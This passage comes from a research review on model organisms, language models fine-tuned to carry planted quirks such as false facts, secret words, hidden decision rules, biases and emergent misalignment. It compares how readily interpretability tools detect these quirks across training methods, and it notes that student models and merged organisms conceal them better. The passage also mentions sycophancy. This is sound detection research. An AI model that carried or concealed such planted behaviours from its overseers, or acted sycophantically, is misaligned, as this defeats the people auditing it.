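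The lesson therefore held, but perhaps not for the expected reason. An irrelevant opening sentence about the question being one of a larger set raised the rate to 62.5%, and the researchers can't explain why.

The other two lessons from model organisms also held when tested on alignment training for Qwen3-32B. Training on another model's writing harmed Qwen's general abilities, and mixing in answers Qwen had generated itself prevented most of the harm. Later training on harmless data could erase the new behaviour without harming those abilities. It is encouraging that all three lessons carried over, but three chosen examples aren't enough to estimate how often lessons fail to carry over. The lessons also concern how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, not which components are responsible.

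### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Model organisms avoid some of the problems of toy models because they are real language models with many other abilities. But a planted behaviour may not work like one that a model acquires in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 organisms based on models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts, some had learned a secret word, one had learned a preference for cats, and others showed emergent misalignment.

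The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these differences into words, and also added them to the organism's activations while it generated text. With the differences added, an organism trained on false claims about baking generated text about cakes even when the prompt was unrelated.

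A language model that had these results and could question the organism up to five times identified the general topic of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. Without the results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. Models with broad chat training showed few or no such traces, so the traces seem to come specifically from narrow fine-tuning.

### Why a planted behaviour may be more localised

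Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. All the training examples share a topic, so the model can do better on them by adding the same vector to its activations everywhere.

Suppose that promoting words about baking lowers the loss by 0.5 on text about baking and raises it by 0.1 on other text. If all the training text is about baking, always promoting these words works as well as promoting them only when they are relevant, so training doesn't teach the model to tell when they are. If only 1% of the text is about baking, always promoting them raises the average loss by 0.094, while promoting them only on baking text lowers it by 0.005. To get that reduction, the model has to recognise the topic, which presumably takes more components than always promoting the words.

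To test the explanation, the researchers took the part of each organism's activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried, so the constant vector was helping on that data. The replacement lowered the loss on ordinary text in two of the three, as expected from overfitting. The third model's activations had changed so much that the test was hard to interpret.

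Fine-tuning can also produce a behaviour by activating components that the model already has, as a single rank-1 adapter does in emergent misalignment. Pretraining has to form the components along with the behaviour. A behaviour planted by fine-tuning may therefore depend on one direction or a few weights, even if its natural counterpart is spread across many components. This is a tendency at most, since refusal of harmful requests comes from broader training and can also depend on very few components.

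### The same behaviour from different training

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They made 61 model organisms from two models with about 1 billion weights each. The organisms treated false facts about baking as true, favoured Italian food in their answers, or brought up submarines in military contexts.

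Some of the model organisms learned their quirk from sample conversations, some from documents that implied it, and some from pairs of better and worse replies. The researchers tried each method with and without unrelated data. They also made a more realistic version by editing part of one model's original preference training data. They adjusted the amount of training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

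The quirk still varied widely in how easily four interpretability tools could reveal it, and no ranking of the training methods held for every quirk and model. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the variation. However, the researchers checked this only for the baking facts.

They also trained 96 student models to copy organisms built on the other base model. The table shows how often an investigator could name the quirk using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

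| Source of the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Student of an organism trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Student of an organism trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Edited data in the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Student of an organism with extra preference training | 6.0% |
| Student of an organism with edited preference training | 4.8% |

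Szablewski and colleagues suggest that student models are harder to interpret because they learn from another model's ordinary replies rather than from the unnatural text that taught that model the quirk. This would fit the overfitting explanation. But a tool's failure to identify a quirk doesn't show that more components produce it, because the quirk might be just as concentrated, in a form the tool can't detect.

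The two studies disagree about whether adding unrelated training data helps. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in web text reliably weakened the traces, even at one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones, although one model then learned the false facts less well. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of relevant and unrelated data, and the oracle's success fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four.

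### What makes an organism realistic

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three criteria for a model organism. It should show the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise. It should keep the original model's knowledge and conversational ability. Its written reasoning and activations should look natural, so that a judge can't tell the reasoning from the original model's and the activations don't reveal the behaviour.

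Published model organisms can show the planted behaviour well and still fail these tests. One set of 80 followed a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. On a scale where the original model scores 100%, they scored 85.7% for conversation and 46.7% for natural reasoning. Retraining them on preference pairs largely restored both scores.

More realistic organisms aren't always harder to read. Among 19 organisms from the *Lottery* collection, those that had kept more general knowledge were easier to read with a method that translates activations into words (a correlation of 0.76). In a new set with planted medical biases, organisms with a gender bias revealed less of it if they had kept more conversational ability, but those with a racial bias revealed more of it if they had kept more medical knowledge. These are only correlations, but they count against assuming that an organism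 is realistic because it is hard to read.

Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against mixing in chat data because it introduced artifacts into the organisms' reasoning, such as frequent bullet points. This conflicts less with Minder and colleagues' advice than it seems to, because the medical organisms had almost no readable traces in their activations before mixing, which left little for it to fix.

They also recommend merging the finished organism with the original model. If fine-tuning changed the weights from W to W + D, a merge that keeps 80% of the change gives W + 0.8D. In one organism, this left the bias about as strong as before while bringing other measures closer to the original model's. But merging makes D smaller without changing its direction. If the planted behaviour works through a single vector, it will still do so after the merge. An organism can therefore meet all three criteria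 even though its planted behaviour has a much simpler mechanism than a natural one would.

None of these studies counted the components behind a planted behaviour and compared them with those behind its natural counterpart. Sycophancy would suit this comparison because many models learn it without anyone planting it. Researchers could plant it in a model that shows little of it, then compare that model with a naturally sycophantic one of similar size by finding the smallest circuit in each that reaches the same level of faithfulness. If the planted circuit were consistently smaller, they would know not to use a model organism's component count as an estimate for natural behaviour.
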